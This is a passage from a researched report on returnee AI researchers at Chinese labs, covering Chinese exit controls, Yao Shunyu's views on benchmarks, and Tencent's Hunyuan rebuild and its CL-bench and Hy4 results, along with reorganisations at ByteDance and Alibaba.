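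California, where OpenAI and much of Google's AI staff are based, also does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there have to rely on trade-secret law. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly involved with Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors also said he had applied to a talent program in Shanghai, so his link to state recruitment is better documented than that of any senior researcher who moved.

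Reports on Wu, Yao, Zhou and Tian contain no such allegation. Trade-secret law covers confidential information such as code, designs and unpublished results, but not a researcher's general skill. Lee argues that the more important loss is tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. A court would find it very hard to stop someone from using such knowledge.

China now places more direct limits on AI staff leaving the country. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. China had long required this of nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Officials choose whom to restrict by how important they think each person is, regardless of rank or employer, according to The Edge Singapore's version of the report,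 *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent*. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 黄 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？* (roughly, "Afraid they will all run off to America?"). Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and it's unclear how many people are affected.

A separate, published regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Exit bans for other offences in the same article last six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security. Sinocism's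 *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in English.

The regulation applies to people who break the rules. It adds no general requirement to get permission before leaving, as the lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in their guide to the regulation, *841 号令深度解读*. China's internet regulator also said that ordinary travellers were not the target (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026). The unpublished approval list is probably the more serious constraint for most AI researchers, because they can be on it without having done anything wrong.

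These limits could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit. A researcher in California considering a senior post in Beijing now has to ask whether they could still attend conferences abroad, visit family in America or go back if the job went badly. It is not publicly known whether Yao or any other senior returnee is on the list. The limits also make it harder for researchers to leave Chinese companies for American ones, as Qiao Siyuan and Jiang Lu did when they left ByteDance in 2025, so China may keep more of the researchers it already has while attracting fewer new ones.

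## What did they change in the labs they joined?

Tencent is the best place to look for a returnee's influence, because Yao Shunyu published his views on where AI research should go eight months before Tencent put him in charge of its language models. There is less evidence about ByteDance and Alibaba, mostly organisation charts, new models and lists of people who left.

### The argument of "The Second Half"

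Yao wrote *The Second Half* (2025) while he was at OpenAI. He argued that in the first half of AI's history, researchers made their names by inventing training methods and model designs. They used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, mainly to show that a method worked. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark it used has about 1,300.

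Yao thinks this half ended when reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for what works, began to succeed across many kinds of task. He divides reinforcement learning into the learning algorithm, the environment the model acts in, and the knowledge the model starts with. Researchers long concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI then put great effort into environments and trained systems to play the video game Dota, but a system trained in one domain was no use in another. Pre-training on text turned out to supply the starting knowledge these systems lacked.

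In 2019 Yao trained a language model to play text adventure games. It needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and the skill didn't carry over to new ones. People do better because they can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that there may be one in a locked chest. Yao's ReAct paper proposed letting a model reason in this way, which helped it apply what it had read to situations it had never trained on.

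This recipe is so general that Yao expects methods built for a single task to matter less. Such a method might improve a score by 5 percent, he writes, and then the next general model improves it by 30 percent without targeting the task. Harder benchmarks help only briefly, because the same recipe soon solves them. The hard part is now choosing what to train for and how to measure it, which he thinks takes skills closer to a product manager's.

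He also thinks the usual benchmarks are too unlike real work, and that this is why AI could pass so many exams without much visible effect on the economy. In most tests a model works alone from start to finish, whereas a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Most tests also treat every task as separate, whereas a software engineer gets faster as she learns a company's code.

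Unsuitable tests are probably only part of the reason. Companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, so AI could be very useful and still barely show up in economic statistics. Yao's essay also assumes that a lab already has the recipe working. OpenAI did, but Hunyuan had to rebuild its training system first, so much of Yao's early work at Tencent was the kind of engineering his essay treats as settled.

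### Rebuilding Hunyuan

Yao found that the Hunyuan team had been chasing public rankings and training its models on data that resembled the tests, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as relayed by 36Kr. Researchers call the second problem benchmark contamination, in which test questions or close copies get into the training data and inflate the score. It is a more basic fault than the ones in Yao's essay, since an uncontaminated score on a badly chosen test at least shows that the model can do something. This is a press account of an internal matter, though it fits how Tencent has since talked about its models.

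Tencent (2026) dates the rebuilding of Hunyuan's infrastructure to late January 2026, about six weeks after it announced Yao's appointment. According to Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, the first model from the new system appeared on 23 April. Three months is very little time to rebuild a training system and train a large model on it, so Tencent probably already had most of the chips, data and engineers.

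The team also began to develop its models together with the products that use them. After the preview, it used feedback from more than 50 products to decide what to fix. Some of the problems were mundane, such as failed calls to other software, answers in the wrong format, and losing track of instructions over a long conversation. Few benchmarks would have shown the team which of these annoyed users most. This approach is close to what Yao recommends in his essay, but it also depended on Tencent having that many products.

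### CL-bench

In February 2026 Tencent and Fudan University published the benchmark *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Yao is the last author, a position that often goes to a senior member of the team. *CL-bench* tests whether a model can learn something new from documents it receives with a task and then apply it. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks, which took about 20 hours per set, or some 10,000 hours in all.

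To stop models from relying on memory, the experts invented material, altered real material or chose very obscure or recent topics. One set of documents contains the legal system of a fictional country. This worked, since a model without the documents solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. Yao had criticised the assumption that every task stands alone, and about half of these tasks build on earlier ones.

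In one task, the model gets the manual for a drone delivery system and assists its operators. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that does not exist. The model should refuse, then write a safe procedure using only commands from the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified the fake command, but its procedure left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met only two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

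| Model | Developer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 18.1% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 17.8% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 17.6% |
| HY 2.0 | Tencent | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 Max | Alibaba | 14.1% |
| Doubao 1.6 | ByteDance | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13.2% |

The average score was 17.2 percent. These scores look worse than they are because a model must meet every requirement to pass a task, and the average task has 16.6. A model that met each requirement 90 percent of the time, with random mistakes, would pass only about 17 percent of such tasks. Still, the weakness doesn't seem easy to fix. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve existing methods, including better retrieval and self-checking, gave limited gains over just showing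 the model the documents.

Tencent had an interest in the ranking because it helped write the test, and its own model beat three of its four Chinese rivals. Dou and colleagues say the experts finished the data after the HY 2.0 models came out, so those models could not have trained on it. If so, the result complicates the story that Yao had to rescue the lab, because HY 2.0 came out before the rebuild and still did fairly well on a new test.

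### Hy3 and Hy4

Tencent released the finished version of Hy3 on 6 July 2026 and has since replaced it with a much larger model, Hy4. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token (a fragment of text) and so cost less to run than if they used all of it.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters in all | Used for each token | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | Preview 23 April, full release 6 July | 295 billion | 21 billion | Text |
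| Hy4 preview | 28 August | 770 billion | 49 billion | Text |
| Hy4 | 4 November | 770 billion | 49 billion | Text, images and video |

Tencent ran a blind test of Hy3 in which 270 experts set tasks from their own work. Hy3 scored 2.67 out of 4, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 2.51. The gap is small, and Tencent organised the test and chose the rival. But tasks from people's own work are less likely to have leaked into training data, so this is better evidence than a public ranking. Tencent also reports Hy3's scores on standard benchmarks, including 78 percent on a version of SWE-bench, the software test that Yao worked on. Hy3 could not take in images, which was its clearest limit.

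Hy4 can, and it can also operate a computer through its screen. Tencent released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 20 November under a licence that allows commercial use, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). In another blind test, 213 finance professionals scored models on 579 tasks. Tencent reports scores of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 2.68 each for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. If scores vary by about a point from task to task, chance could easily explain Hy4's lead over DeepSeek, but not over the other two. DeepSeek's entry also appears to be one of its smaller models, because Tencent uses "flash" for the smaller version of Hy4.

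Tencent's internal error rates are harder to use. The company says Hy3's rate of made-up statements fell from 12.5 to 5.4 percent during development, and Hy4's fell from 12.95 percent in the preview to 7.2 percent in the final model. The tests probably differed between the two models, in which case the figures can't be used to compare them. If the tests were the same, Hy4 makes things up more often than the smaller model it replaced.

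Independent results are less flattering. Jing Daily's *Tencent touts new AI model it claims outperforms Z.AI, Moonshot* described the preview's lead in Tencent's own blind test as slim and outside benchmarks as "messier". In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 21 November, Yao's team said Hy4 had a lot of room to improve, especially in post-training, and that a much larger model was planned, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. The team also said it doesn't deliberately chase leaderboards, although Tencent's marketing staff had announced Hy4 by saying it ranked among the world's leading open-source models.

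### The reorganisation at Tencent

Yao's authority grew quickly. In December 2025 he began leading Tencent's new departments for AI infrastructure and language models. In March 2026 Tencent reportedly disbanded its AI Lab, the research group that had hired Yu Dong from Microsoft nine years earlier. In late July Tencent merged the language and multimodal departments into one foundation-model department under Yao.

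The merger made technical sense because a model that understands pictures and text together is easier to build if the same people control both parts. Hy4 gained vision about three months later, but this is weak evidence that the merger helped, since the vision work may have started before July.

The merger also left Bo Liefeng, the former head of the multimodal department, without a clear job. He had joined Hunyuan only a year earlier. Within a month, a source predicted that his role would change, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says*. Tian Yonglong, newly arrived from OpenAI, took over multimodal models by September, and Bo began the process of leaving in November.

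Pang Tianyu, who led reinforcement learning for multimodal models, also left after about nine months. He had worked at a lab in Singapore and announced his move to Tencent on 30 January. A source quoted by the Chinese outlet DoNews expected him to start a company. Leaders who bring in their own managers usually lose some of the old ones, but neither departure shows that Yao drove people out.

### ByteDance and Seed

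When Wu joined ByteDance in February 2025, the company separated research from applications. He took over research, and Zhu Wenjia kept applications. The South China Morning Post reported that Wu's team now included Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI who had joined ByteDance the year before. A split like this can protect slow research from product deadlines, but ByteDance had already committed to long-term research a month before Wu came, when it set up its Seed Edge programme.

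A year later, in February 2026, ByteDance released Seed 2.0, a new generation of its foundation models, and Seedance 2.0, which generates video. Wu had been there long enough to influence both. Credit for Seedance is especially hard to divide because Jiang Lu had already been running ByteDance's video research for a year when Wu joined.

Later in 2026 Seed's foundation-model team created four departments: Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat. TechNode, which reported the names, doesn't say whether the departments report to Wu. The Work department trains models for business uses and agents, and the Chat department for consumer conversation. These two bring product work into the team that builds the models, which partly undoes the separation of 2025. ByteDance's approach is now similar to Tencent's, under a leader with a very different background from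 Yao's.

Seed also lost nearly 70 technical specialists in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent, according to a Jiemian report that ChinaTechNews picked up through the outlet Tech Planet. They included Xiao Xuefeng, who had run Seed's platform for visual AI, and Zhang Chi, an infrastructure specialist. A smaller group went to Alibaba to work on reinforcement learning and training infrastructure. These exits are weak evidence about Wu's leadership because Seed has a very large staff and rivals were paying heavily for its engineers.

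Many of the 30 people Tencent hired from a rival had just been working there on infrastructure, data and visual computing, the areas Tencent's Hunyuan team was rebuilding. Together they may have helped Tencent as much as Yao, the chief scientist it hired from OpenAI, although Yao's reputation may also have helped to attract them.

### Alibaba and Qwen

Very little is publicly known about what Zhou Hao has changed at Alibaba since he took over Qwen's post-training from Yu Bowen. Yu left at about the same time as Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead.

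It is unclear whether Zhou's arrival from Google pushed out Yu and Lin, who had helped build Qwen. Alibaba could just as well have hired Zhou because it expected to lose Yu, and Lin had a reason to leave regardless, because investors were enthusiastic about agent companies. Any gains in later Qwen models will also be hard to attribute to Zhou, since he took over a team with years of work behind it.

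### How much credit do the new leaders deserve?

The case for Yao's personal influence is strongest for the direction of Hunyuan's work. He argued in his essay for tests closer to real work, and Hunyuan published such a test ten months later. By July 2026 it had also asked experts to judge Hy3 on their own tasks. But judging by ByteDance's product departments, Chinese labs seem to have been moving this way anyway.

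His effect on model quality is much harder to isolate. Hy4 uses 2.3 times as many parameters per token as Hy3, so training it on the same amount of text would take roughly 2.3 times as much computing power. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the extra computing power. A chief scientist can argue for it and use it well or badly, but the company has to provide it.

At Tencent's anniversary on 11 November, its founder, Ma Huateng, told staff that they faced a life-or-death change and that the company was already a little late. He said half of them should defend the existing businesses and half should look for new ones built around AI, according to 凤凰网. A person close to Tencent told the outlet that rumours of 50 percent layoffs came from a misreading of this speech. Yao's appointment was part of the same push, so he arrived along with more money, recruits and attention from the top.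 With those advantages, Tencent might have produced a better model in 2026 under almost any competent leader.

DeepSeek shows that a Chinese lab can reach the frontier without a leader from an American lab. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and ran a hedge fund in China. DeepSeek had already overtaken ByteDance's chatbot when ByteDance brought in Wu. DeepSeek has also lost very few core staff, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have lost and replaced senior people.

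But DeepSeek never needed anyone to merge its teams, because Liang built the research company from scratch and could choose everyone in it. Tencent has about 110,000 employees and had separate teams for language, images and basic research, each with its own managers. An outsider with a famous name and direct access to the president may be most useful for merging teams like these.
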